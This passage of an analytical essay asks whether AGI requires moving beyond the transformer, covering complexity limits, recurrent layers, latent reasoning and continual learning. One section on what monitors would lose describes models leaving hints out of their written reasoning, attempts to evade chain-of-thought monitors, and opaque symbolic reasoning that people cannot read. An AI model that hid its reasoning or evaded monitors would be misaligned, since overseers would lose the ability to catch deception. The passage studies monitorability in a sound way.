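Siems and colleagues skipped this work by using the transformer's settings for every design, assuming the best settings don't depend on the mixer. If that assumption is wrong, their results probably understate KDA's lead. KDA won anyway, but a design that needed very different settings might have lost for that reason alone.

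Still, Jones's claim doesn't show where to find the better design or how much better it would be. It is a good argument for spending some research money on unusual ideas, but it is a weak forecast because the same failures would occur if the transformer were close to the best available design.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals, so a better design might lose. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had its central methods decades before they had graphics processors, which were built for video games and turned out to be good at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need.

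The transformer fits this account quite well, because its parallel training keeps a graphics processor busy and the LSTM's token-by-token training does not. Models using the delta rule also had to be trained token by token until 2024, so any earlier large-scale comparison with attention was partly a comparison of the available software.

Software still influences which ideas people try. Siems and colleagues propose a variant of KDA whose forget gates can take negative values, which the existing kernels could not store. They moved the minus signs into the keys and queries so that the old kernels would work, and with modified kernels the variant kept 96 to 97 per cent of KDA's speed. An idea that needed entirely new kernels would have taken much more work to test, because they would have had to write the kernels before they knew whether the idea was any good.

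One reply is that early transformers fitted their hardware badly too. Until 2022, the usual way of computing attention wrote the whole n × n table of scores to the processor's main memory and read it back, so the processor spent much of its time waiting for data. *FlashAttention*, published that year by Dao, Fu and colleagues, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table. It trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast as earlier implementations. By then the transformer had dominated language modelling for years, so a design with a large enough advantage can apparently succeed before it has efficient software.

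The reply is only partly right. Attention was slower than it could have been, but it already trained much faster than the LSTM, which was the comparison that mattered in 2017. A challenger today has to compete with attention after years of optimisation, on processors now designed with transformers in mind.

This no longer seems to be a serious obstacle for linear recurrent layers, since Moonshot has trained a model as large as K3 with KDA. It may still be an obstacle for networks whose state changes nonlinearly, such as the LSTM, because the chunk-by-chunk methods depend on a linear update. Nobody has trained such a network with a frontier budget, so it is unknown how well one would perform.

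### Thin evidence for the more radical rivals

Some challengers claim to do without attention altogether, but their evidence is often much weaker than the headlines suggest. In October 2025, the company Manifest AI released Brumby-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model with no attention layers. The company reported results comparable to those of similar transformers for a training cost of about $4,000. But it started from the weights of Qwen3-14B-Base, an attention model that Alibaba had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Manifest AI replaced the attention layers with a recurrent layer called power retention, then trained the model briefly so that it could adapt.

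Most of Brumby's knowledge presumably comes from the earlier training. The experiment is useful evidence that a converted model can keep that knowledge, and Brumby did so better than Bao's small conversion to KDA, which lost much of its exam performance. The experiment provides very little evidence of how well a power-retention network would learn from scratch, which a replacement for the transformer would have to do. The $4,000 also leaves out the cost of training Qwen3, so it isn't a fair measure of the new layer's efficiency.

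The model in Zhang Chong's *Attention Is Not What You Need* (2025) does learn from scratch. It replaces attention with operations on a Grassmann manifold, a geometric space whose points are subspaces, such as planes through the origin. But the paper's language models have only 13 to 18 million parameters, less than half as many as the smallest model Siems and colleagues trained. They were trained on WikiText-2, a collection of about two million tokens, and their perplexity was 10 to 15 per cent worse than that of transformers of the same size.

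Starting behind does not rule the design out, since a design that improves faster with size could also start behind. But Zhang would need results across a wide range of sizes to show that this one does. A range from 13 to 18 million parameters is too narrow to estimate that rate of improvement, so the results don't show whether the gap would close or widen in a larger model.

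## What can a transformer not compute in one pass, and does that matter?

Making a model larger lowers its average error, but some problems may stay out of reach at any size. In a single pass, a transformer can carry out only as many sequential steps as its layers allow, so it can't reliably solve problems that need more steps as the input grows. This limit matters less when a model writes out its intermediate steps, because it then makes many passes. But long reasoning done this way takes a lot of computation, which is a large part of why developers are interested in designs that reason without writing.

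### Following the cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and a text lists three swaps by position: 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. The ball moves to position 3, then to position 5, where it stays. A person can follow it with a finger, one step per swap. A transformer reads all the swaps at once and has to locate the ball within a fixed number of layers, whether the text lists three swaps or 3,000.

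A transformer doesn't need a separate layer for each swap, because it can combine two neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of the cups, then combine neighbouring rearrangements in the same way. This pairing takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) made the limit precise by comparing transformers with circuits, which pass bits through layers of simple gates. The complexity class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a constant number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT, these circuits have threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. A single threshold gate can detect whether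 most of a million bits are ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such circuits can simulate any transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, so these transformers cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ in one pass.

The cup problem is probably one of them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives it as an example of a problem complete for NC¹, the class whose circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. "Complete" means that a constant-depth solution to this problem would give one for every problem in NC¹. Constant depth is enough for up to four cups, but not for five unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class. The same structure appears in chess games (if the notation gives only the squares a piece moves from and to), in code that swaps variables, and in stories where characters trade possessions.

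The result rests on several assumptions:

- The transformer has limited precision. This is realistic, since the logarithm of a million is about 20 bits and real models use 16 or 32. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond practical use.
- TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes. Most specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The model must give the exact answer for every input, however long. A limit of this kind doesn't rule out success on short lists.
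- The model answers in one pass and can't read its own earlier output.

The requirement about length makes the result much weaker in practice. Combining a million swaps in pairs would take 20 rounds, and a 60-layer model has three layers for each round, so it may well be deep enough for any list a user would supply. But training may not find the pairing method. In experiments by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, transformers with a fixed number of layers failed to learn to combine rearrangements of five objects, while a simple recurrent network learned to do it with one layer. Transformers also struggled with easier tracking problems that the theory doesn't show to be impossible for them.

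### Which recurrent layers escape the limit

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved that the state-space models S4 and Mamba also fall within TC⁰, although they look better suited to the cups because they carry a state forward from one token to the next. In Mamba, each token can only rescale each entry of the state separately and add something to it, and the order of several rescalings doesn't change their combined effect. But the order of swaps can change where the ball ends up. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping the cups in positions 1 and 2 and then those in positions 2 and 3 leaves it in position 3, while the reverse order leaves it in position 2.

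The delta rule can mix entries of the state, but in its usual form it can't tell whether someone has flipped a light switch an odd or even number of times, which is an even simpler task than the cups. A single number h can store the answer if each flip replaces h with 1 − h, which multiplies it by −1 and adds 1. If the multiplier has to be positive, repeated flips push h steadily towards a limit or off to infinity, and at finite precision odd and even counts eventually look the same. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proved that this failure also affects delta-rule networks whose strengths stay between 0 and 1.

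Their remedy is to let the strength β go up to 2. Take two cups and a memory of (1, 0), meaning the ball is under the first. With the key (0.71, −0.71), the value 0 and β = 1, the delta-rule update gives (0.5, 0.5), and the ball's position is lost. With β = 2, the same update gives (0, 1), which is the result of swapping the cups. Grazzi and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with this wider range of β. These models predicted ordinary text about as well as the originals, and the DeltaNet version predicted code and mathematics better.

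Siems and colleagues propose a variant of KDA in which the wider range and the negative forget gates together let a single update rotate the memory. They proved that one such layer can track any rearrangement of four cups and that three layers are enough for any fixed number of cups. In their tests, the version with both changes performed best on sequences longer than those in training.

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares what each kind of layer can compute with how well it runs in parallel. The table follows that analysis. Its results depend on standard conjectures, and its depths leave out constant factors.

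| Sequence mixer | Follows five cups at any length? | Follows a chain of links through a graph at any length? | Sequential depth for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | No | No | About 20 |
| Mamba | No | No | About 20 |
| DeltaNet and RWKV-7 | Yes, if the update has a wide enough range | No | About 60 |
| Nonlinear recurrent network | Yes | Yes | About 400 |

They also trained small models on graphs with up to 100 nodes and tested them on graphs with up to 300. Each node had at most one outgoing link, and the model had to say whether a path led from one node to another. All the models did well at the sizes used in training, but only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed nearly perfect on larger graphs. On a task that multiplies a long series of small matrices, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 also held up well, while the transformer and Mamba did not.

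In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. The delta rule shows that a design can exceed those limits somewhat without giving up much parallelism, since it adds real ability with a threefold increase in depth. A nonlinear network adds more ability but increases depth twentyfold, the same obstacle that held back the LSTM.

### What a fixed memory can copy

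Recurrent layers have the opposite weakness, because their memory has a fixed size. If texts are long enough, at least two different ones must leave the memory in the same state, and the model then can't copy both correctly.

Experiments can show how soon the limit matters. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, gave small models random pairs of tokens and later asked for the second token of each pair. Several kinds of linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in memory, and changing the number of parameters made little difference. From this they predicted that a layer with as much memory as one in their language models could recall about 3,600 pairs drawn from a larger vocabulary. They then trained a DeltaNet layer with that much memory on texts of 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs each, and it recalled 3,442.

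This is far below the physical limit. Copying random tokens took about 30 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, those numbers could hold 480 bits, but identifying one token in the vocabulary of 4,096 takes only 12.

Ordinary language models did much worse than these specially trained layers. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models of about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens, then gave them a passage followed by a copy of it and measured how often they correctly predicted the next token of the copy. With passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model was right 95.4 per cent of the time and DeltaNet 56 per cent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet scored about 50 per cent, roughly the same as when it hadn't seen the passage before.

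After further training on copying, the same DeltaNet model reached 99.8 per cent at 4,096 tokens. Its memory had enough room, but ordinary training had not taught the model to use it. Lindqvist and Orvieto say the likely reason is that only about 1.7 per cent of tokens in their sample of ordinary text complete a rare pair of tokens that has already appeared in the same context. When the source passage was absent, however, the extra training reduced the model's accuracy on the next token from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

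A milder method, which repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helps to predict, worked better. A KDA model trained this way throughout scored 48.9 per cent at extracting facts from documents, close to the 52.1 per cent of a softmax model with standard training, though it was modestly worse at general prediction. The recall gap between today's recurrent layers and attention therefore comes partly from training. Better training can't remove the limit of a fixed-size memory, so exact recall from a text of any length still requires a cache that grows with the text.

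### Why exact attention costs n²

There is good reason to think that no algorithm can avoid the quadratic running time of full attention. Suppose someone has a million lists of zeros and ones and wants to know whether any two have no 1 in the same place, which would make their dot product zero. For lists of moderate length, no known method is substantially faster than comparing all of the roughly half a trillion pairs. A substantially faster method would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is roughly the conjecture that no algorithm can do much better than brute force on the hardest logical puzzles.

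Attention computes these same dot products. If the lists serve as queries and keys, a pair with a dot product of zero changes the attention weights detectably, so a fast algorithm for attention would also find the pair quickly. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) uses reductions of this kind to show that computing attention exactly, or with some kinds of approximation, takes quadratic time unless the hypothesis is false.

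*Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that an algorithm can approximate attention in almost linear time if the numbers in the queries and keys stay small, so that no token gets a much higher weight than the rest. Once the numbers pass a threshold that grows very slowly with the length of the text, no algorithm can approximate it that fast. The extra computation is therefore needed to select a few tokens sharply, an ability that linear attention gives up.

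The bound also applies to the transformer's rivals. Alman and Yu (2024) showed in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* that a transformer can solve certain problems of finding similar documents in a single pass. If a related conjecture holds, no faster-than-quadratic design can do the same, whatever its layers look like.

All of this concerns the worst case, and ordinary text may rarely contain such problems. The bound also allows any constant-factor reduction in computation. DeepSeek-V4's indexer makes such a reduction, but its computation still grows quadratically with input length.

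### Writing out the steps

A model that writes a chain of thought doesn't have to solve the cup problem in one pass. It can write the ball's position after each swap: 3, then 5, then 5 again. Each pass then has to apply only one swap to the last position written, which a few layers can do however long the list of swaps is.

A transformer layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but never what higher layers computed. The written token matters because a result from layer 60 can return to layer 1 only if the model outputs it as a token.

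*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can follow the cups and solve any other problem a machine with a fixed number of states can solve. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

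Generating the extra tokens takes time and memory. For 1,000 swaps, a model with 60 layers has to run 60,000 layers in sequence instead of 60, and the KV cache takes up more space. Each token also carries little information forward. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys at most 15 bits, whereas the vector used to choose it holds thousands of numbers.

The TC⁰ result is a weak argument that AGI can't be a transformer, because today's reasoning models write at length before they answer. Recurrent layers are better at tracking state, but this hasn't given them a decisive advantage, partly because a transformer can track the cups in writing or by running a short program. The recurrent layer therefore mostly saves tokens.

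### Looped transformers and continuous thoughts

Latent reasoning aims to get the extra steps without generating tokens. The simplest way is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala et al., 2025) found that looping a small stack of layers came close to the performance of a much deeper ordinary transformer on reasoning tasks. It also proved that a looped transformer can imitate a chain of thought, with one loop for each written step.

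In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built a larger version with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It has eight layers but can repeat the middle four, so with 32 repetitions a token passes through 132 layers. More repetitions improved its results on some reasoning tests.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought? Decoding the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (2025), an outside study of the same model, found little evidence that the loops carry out recognisable intermediate steps. On arithmetic, extra loops improved results only slightly, and the model still did much worse than models that write out their reasoning.

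The Ouro models have had far more training, on 7.7 trillion tokens. They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and normally loop four times. Their developers reported that they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. That would save a lot of memory for weights, but it wouldn't save as much computation, because each loop takes as much computation as a pass through new layers.

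Looping a fixed number of times doesn't remove the depth limit either. A model that always loops four times still has a constant depth, which is four times greater. To follow the cups through a list of any length, a model needs more loops as the list grows, though the number of loops could grow as slowly as the number of rounds of pairing.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced another method, called Coconut, which feeds the vector from the network's last layer back in as the next input without first turning it into a word. This vector can represent several possible continuations at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. In a graph search, for example, the model can represent all the nodes it has reached so far and expand them together.

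Coconut was a small experiment based on GPT-2, an early language model. Its model scored 97.0 per cent on a logic test that requires planning, against 77.5 per cent for the same model with a written chain of thought. On school mathematics it scored only 34.1 per cent, against 42.9. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, a Pathway paper, point out that much of the success on logic came from the training schedule, which replaces written steps with vectors a few at a time. Versions trained on that schedule but without continuous thoughts recovered much of the gain.

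Both looped transformers and Coconut keep full attention, so an AGI built on either would still count as a transformer by most tests.

### Small recursive puzzle solvers

The most striking results for latent reasoning come from very small networks that solve puzzles rather than converse. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang, Li and colleagues presented in 2025, has 27 million parameters and two modules built from transformer layers. The fast module updates its state several times for each update of the slow one, and the model refines its answer over many rounds. It was trained with an approximate form of backpropagation.

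HRM scored about 40 per cent on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, more than many much larger language models at the time. Each puzzle in the test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, checked the result in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) and found that HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden tasks. When the foundation replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the score came within about five percentage points of HRM's. Repeatedly refining the answer contributed much more to the score than the hierarchy did.

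Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in *Less is More* (2025). The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network of about 7 million parameters. It scored about 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 40 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation tested it on hidden tasks. The ARC version uses attention. On Sudoku, whose grid is always the same size, TRM did better with a layer of fixed connections between cells than with attention (87 per cent against 75), so recursion can work without attention in at least one narrow setting.

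These scores are hard to compare with those of a language model. Engdahl and colleagues explain that HRM and TRM train on the example pairs from the evaluation tasks themselves and learn a separate identity vector for each puzzle. A new puzzle therefore needs a new round of training, and the foundation put the cost at $1.48 per task for HRM and $1.76 for TRM.

Ordinary transformers have since caught up. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Vakde also trained it on the evaluation puzzles' examples and gave each puzzle its own vector, and it scored about the same as HRM and TRM. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a transformer with 75 million parameters reached about 76 per cent on the public tasks after a little over four hours of training and testing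 on one processor. Its designers adapted it to two-dimensional grids and added many altered copies of the training examples.

Developers reported these figures themselves, but the figures make it doubtful that recursion explains the earlier success. Much of that success seems to come from careful data preparation and training for one kind of puzzle. HRM's successor, HRM-Text, is more relevant to AGI. It has a billion parameters and works with language. Engdahl and colleagues describe its results on knowledge, reading and mathematics as strong, but it is still very small compared with leading models.

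### The Dragon Hatchling

Pathway's design departs further from the transformer than the looped models do. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduced a brain-inspired network of many artificial neurons whose activity is never negative, with most of them inactive at any moment. The GPU version uses linear attention over these neurons. The paper reported that it performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

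BDH-CQ, from August 2026, adds latent reasoning. Its calculation has two stages. The model first reads the example pairs of a puzzle one at a time and updates its memory S after each. It then places the question in a separate workspace H and revises it repeatedly:

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

The function F and the memory S stay the same throughout, and after the last round the model converts H into an answer. BDH-CQ doesn't train on the evaluation tasks or adjust any weights for a new puzzle. It learns each rule from the examples alone, which is a harder task than the one HRM and TRM were given.

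BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters, solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks (29.5 per cent) with two attempts per task. More rounds of revision improved the score, which was 21 per cent at the lowest setting. Engdahl and colleagues calculate a cost of $0.0007 per task, based on 0.85 seconds on a rented processor. Elsewhere in the paper, they give $0.00265 for a setting with the same score and don't explain the difference.

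TechRadar's *11X cheaper than ChatGPT* takes the result as proof that AI doesn't need to think out loud. It compares BDH-CQ, which was trained for this type of puzzle, with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna, a general language model that scored 34.2 per cent at its low setting for about $0.008 per task. Small specialised transformers are a fairer comparison. Vakde's solved 44 per cent, and if his 67 cents covers all 400 tasks, it cost about $0.0017 per task, including training. BDH-CQ's cost figure excludes training. The TechRadar article also notes that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 97 to 98 per cent, for $0.50 to $0.60 per task.

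Further tests by Engdahl and colleagues show that, even with the extra rounds, the model often fails to extend a procedure to more steps than its examples contain, although latent reasoning is meant to allow longer procedures. In their puzzles, the model had to sort coloured bars by height, given examples with two to four bars. It was nearly perfect up to five bars, but it solved 29 of 36 cases with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. Adding one example with eight bars raised the eight-bar result to about half. The model did better on tests of memory, applying newly defined colour substitutions correctly in all 96 cases.

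Outside checks are limited. The "independent" audit that reproduced the score came from researchers at Bielik AI and New York University who are co-authors of the paper, and they didn't have access to the weights. Pathway also keeps the exact update rules and the training recipe secret. The paper says that early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters follow scaling laws like the transformer's, but it gives no data. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports the researchers' view that a "post-transformer" era has begun, but a score of 29.5 per cent on one kind of puzzle is much too little evidence for that.

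### What monitors would lose

People and monitoring software can read written reasoning, a benefit that efficiency comparisons leave out. If a model plans to cheat on a test or deceive a user, the plan may appear in its chain of thought before it acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers should consider this when they choose an architecture, because latent reasoning could remove this opportunity for monitoring.

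The depth limit gives their argument a firmer basis. When a task needs more sequential steps than a transformer has layers, the model has to pass some intermediate results through its own output. Loops relax this constraint by reusing layers. Geiping and colleagues' model has eight layers, which become 132 at 32 repetitions, so it can follow a much longer line of reasoning before it produces any text.

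The usual reply is that a model's written reasoning was never a complete record of how it reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

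That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't make latent reasoning harmless. A model can use a simple hint within one pass, so it doesn't need to write about it. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that when a task was difficult enough that the model had to write out its reasoning, the model had much more trouble hiding what it was doing. A monitor that misses short reasoning but catches long reasoning is still useful, particularly if the most dangerous plans take many steps. Some won't, and a harmful decision may need no more computation than using a hint.

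Keeping the transformer wouldn't guarantee readable reasoning either. In Abstract-CoT, a method from Engdahl and colleagues, a language model reasons in a short sequence of invented symbols instead of words. It used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning and performed nearly as well. The model still produces one token at a time, but a person can't read the tokens. Outsiders also can't tell whether the strongest closed models already do part of their reasoning in loops or vectors.

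## Does general intelligence need abilities that transformers lack?

Several prominent researchers think that today's models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, and that more training compute won't supply them. Their objections are mostly about how models learn, not how much a transformer can compute in one pass. They say that models stop learning once training ends, need far more data than people do, and don't understand how the physical world behaves. Each of these gaps is partly real, but seems to come mainly from the training objective or the way the weights change, so closing it might not require replacing attention.

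### The people who expect a break

Yann LeCun is the most categorical of the skeptics. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the AI publication Transformer). He now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs, and holds the same view. At the RAISE conference in July 2026, he explained why he considers large language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). On 16 September, he told an audience in Paris that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*). He thinks they have an enormous memory and retrieve from it well, but don't invent new solutions.

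Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He compares current models to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and become one of the best at it. A classmate who did nearly as well after 100 hours will probably have the better career. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), which dates the conversation to 25 November 2025, reports his prediction that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what models can do. In the interview he blames the training recipe for the poor generalization and does not single out attention.

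Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left in January 2026, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that current models have no good mechanism for updating what they know, so when they fail at something, "you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly". According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), he had expected large-scale reinforcement learning to produce AGI in 2025. It raised test scores, but the gains did not fully carry over to messier problems outside the laboratory.

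Tworek then founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini. At its launch the company promised designs that scale better than transformers, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. By August 2026 it was seeking up to $500 million (Axios, 2026). According to 机器之心, however, both founders think the next architecture does not need to discard the transformer entirely. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek says AGI will probably arrive no later than 2029.

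In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told students he would bet that there is "another new architecture to find" that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Gary Marcus, who has argued since at least 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI, believes Altman now agrees with him. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus contrasts the remark with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

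The headline overstates what Altman said. He was answering a question about which research area was undervalued, and added that models were now clever enough to help with the search. Someone could expect transformers to reach AGI in 2028 and still bet that AI researchers would find a much better architecture in 2029. Altman's remark is good evidence that he doesn't think the transformer is the best possible design, but weak evidence that he thinks it will fall short of AGI.

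### The people who expect additions to be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2026 that his company saw no wall ahead. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, takes him to mean that progress will come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, not ever larger pre-training runs. In August 2025, Amodei had said that continual learning might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

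Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and gave a roughly 50 per cent chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, according to the publication Transformer. His examples of what might be missing include continual learning and better memory. He also rejects the phrase "dead end" and expects large foundation models to be a key component of the final system, according to the description of a Manifold market on the subject. Marcus therefore isn't quite right to list him among those who have lost faith in scaling.

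Even if Hassabis is right that ideas are missing, AGI could still be a transformer, because a new idea about memory could be an addition to the network or a change in how it learns. Tworek's view also allows for a transformer-based AGI, given what he says may survive. The two disagree less than the word "break" suggests. Of the three, only LeCun thinks language models are the wrong starting point.

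Nearly everyone quoted here has money at stake. LeCun, Sutskever and Tworek run companies that make sense only if the large laboratories are missing something. Amodei's company is raising and spending enormous sums on the opposite assumption. But laboratories also hedge, as OpenAI did recently when it hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, to study new architectures.

### Learning after training ends

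A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. If a user corrects the model, it can use the correction for the rest of that conversation but not in the next one. Training the model further on what it encounters in use could make corrections last, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a network learned earlier.

A network with two weights shows why. Suppose it multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and both weights start at 1. It correctly outputs 2 for the input (1,1). If it is then trained to output 3 for (1,0), gradient descent raises the first weight from 1 to 3 and leaves the second alone, because only the first affects that output. The network now outputs 4 for (1,1). Weights of 3 and −1 would give the correct output for both inputs. Gradient descent will find them if the training keeps mixing in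 the old example, but not if it uses only the new one.

Researchers described this effect in small networks in the late 1980s, long before transformers existed, and it also occurs in LSTMs. It can affect any network that stores many facts in the same weights and adjusts those weights for one fact at a time, so replacing the sequence mixer would not obviously help. The brain seems to avoid the problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which quickly stores new memories in patterns of neurons that overlap little, and the neocortex, which changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

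A similar division of labour can work inside a transformer. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) gave a small transformer a large table of memory entries, of which each token uses only a few. To teach the model new facts, they updated only the entries that those facts activated unusually strongly. Its score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when all the weights were trained on the same facts and 71 per cent with a popular method that trains a small add-on. The result covers one small model and one kind of knowledge, but the forgetting depended heavily on which weights changed, and the model still used attention.

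### Layers that learn while they read

Other researchers put the learning inside the sequence mixer. The delta rule already does this in a simple way, by taking one step of gradient descent on a memory matrix for each token. Test-time training layers replace the matrix with a small neural network, which can store more complicated relations between keys and values. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Yu Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested such layers in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. These models kept improving with more context up to 32,000 tokens, whereas Mamba stopped improving at about 16,000.

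Titans, a design from Google, adds momentum and forgetting. If M stands for the weights of the memory network and U for the change that each token makes to them, the update is

Uₜ = ηₜUₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇L(Mₜ₋₁)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Uₜ

where:

- L is the squared difference between the value the memory returns for the new key and the actual value, and ∇L is its slope with respect to the weights. The slope is steep when the token is surprising, so surprising tokens change the memory most.
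- θₜ is the step size.
- ηₜ carries over part of the previous change. If a surprising event takes several sentences to describe, the later sentences also get recorded, even if they are predictable in themselves.
- αₜ is the fraction of the old memory that the layer forgets.

If M is a matrix and there is no momentum or forgetting, this reduces to the delta rule. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni introduced the design in *Titans* (2024), where they combined the memory with attention over more recent text. They reported that their models, which had fewer than a billion parameters, could find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an outside reimplementation, found that Titans did not always beat established designs, but that the memory module consistently improved on attention alone.

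Nested learning, from the same group, extends the idea to several speeds. Some parts of the network update every few tokens, others much more rarely, and the slow parts help determine how the fast parts learn. In principle, this lets a model learn details immediately and lasting lessons gradually. *The Post-Transformer Era* notes that the group has tested its model, Hope, only at about 1.3 billion parameters, and that nobody has worked out how such a model should choose what to keep in long-term memory.

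These results are promising for long texts, but they are still some way from what Tworek wants. In the experiments with test-time training layers, the memory resets with each new text, so the model has not learned on the job. Keeping the memory between users would raise further problems, such as leaking one customer's information to another or letting someone teach the model falsehoods.

A transformer can also learn while reading without an exotic layer. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) used a transformer with sliding-window attention and kept training it on the text it was reading, by having it predict each next token and adjusting some of its per-position layers. They describe this as continual learning rather than a change in architecture. At 3 billion parameters, the model gained as much from longer contexts as a transformer with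 full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse than full attention at retrieving exact details, as models with compressed memory usually are.

### Can notes replace learning?

The easiest solution to the problem is to leave the weights unchanged and give the model a longer context or an archive it can search. Tworek thinks this is too limited. He gives the example of a coding tool that has to compress its context after a while, and argues that a system that can recall only the last few tens of minutes has not learned in any lasting sense.

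How much a transformer's memory limits it depends on what the system has to remember. An office worker who reads and hears 20,000 words on each of 250 working days takes in five million words a year, or perhaps seven million tokens. A context of a million tokens would hold about seven weeks of that, and a searchable archive could easily hold all of it, so storage is not much of a constraint, at least for text.

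Notes can carry facts more easily than skill. A note can record that a customer dislikes long emails or that a certain test always fails on Tuesdays, but it probably can't make a model a better mathematician. Models already have a great deal of skill when they are released, though, and a company can train the next version on what the current one got wrong. Tworek replies that the laboratory is then doing the learning, not the model. That is a fair description, but an employer may not care if the next version comes soon enough.

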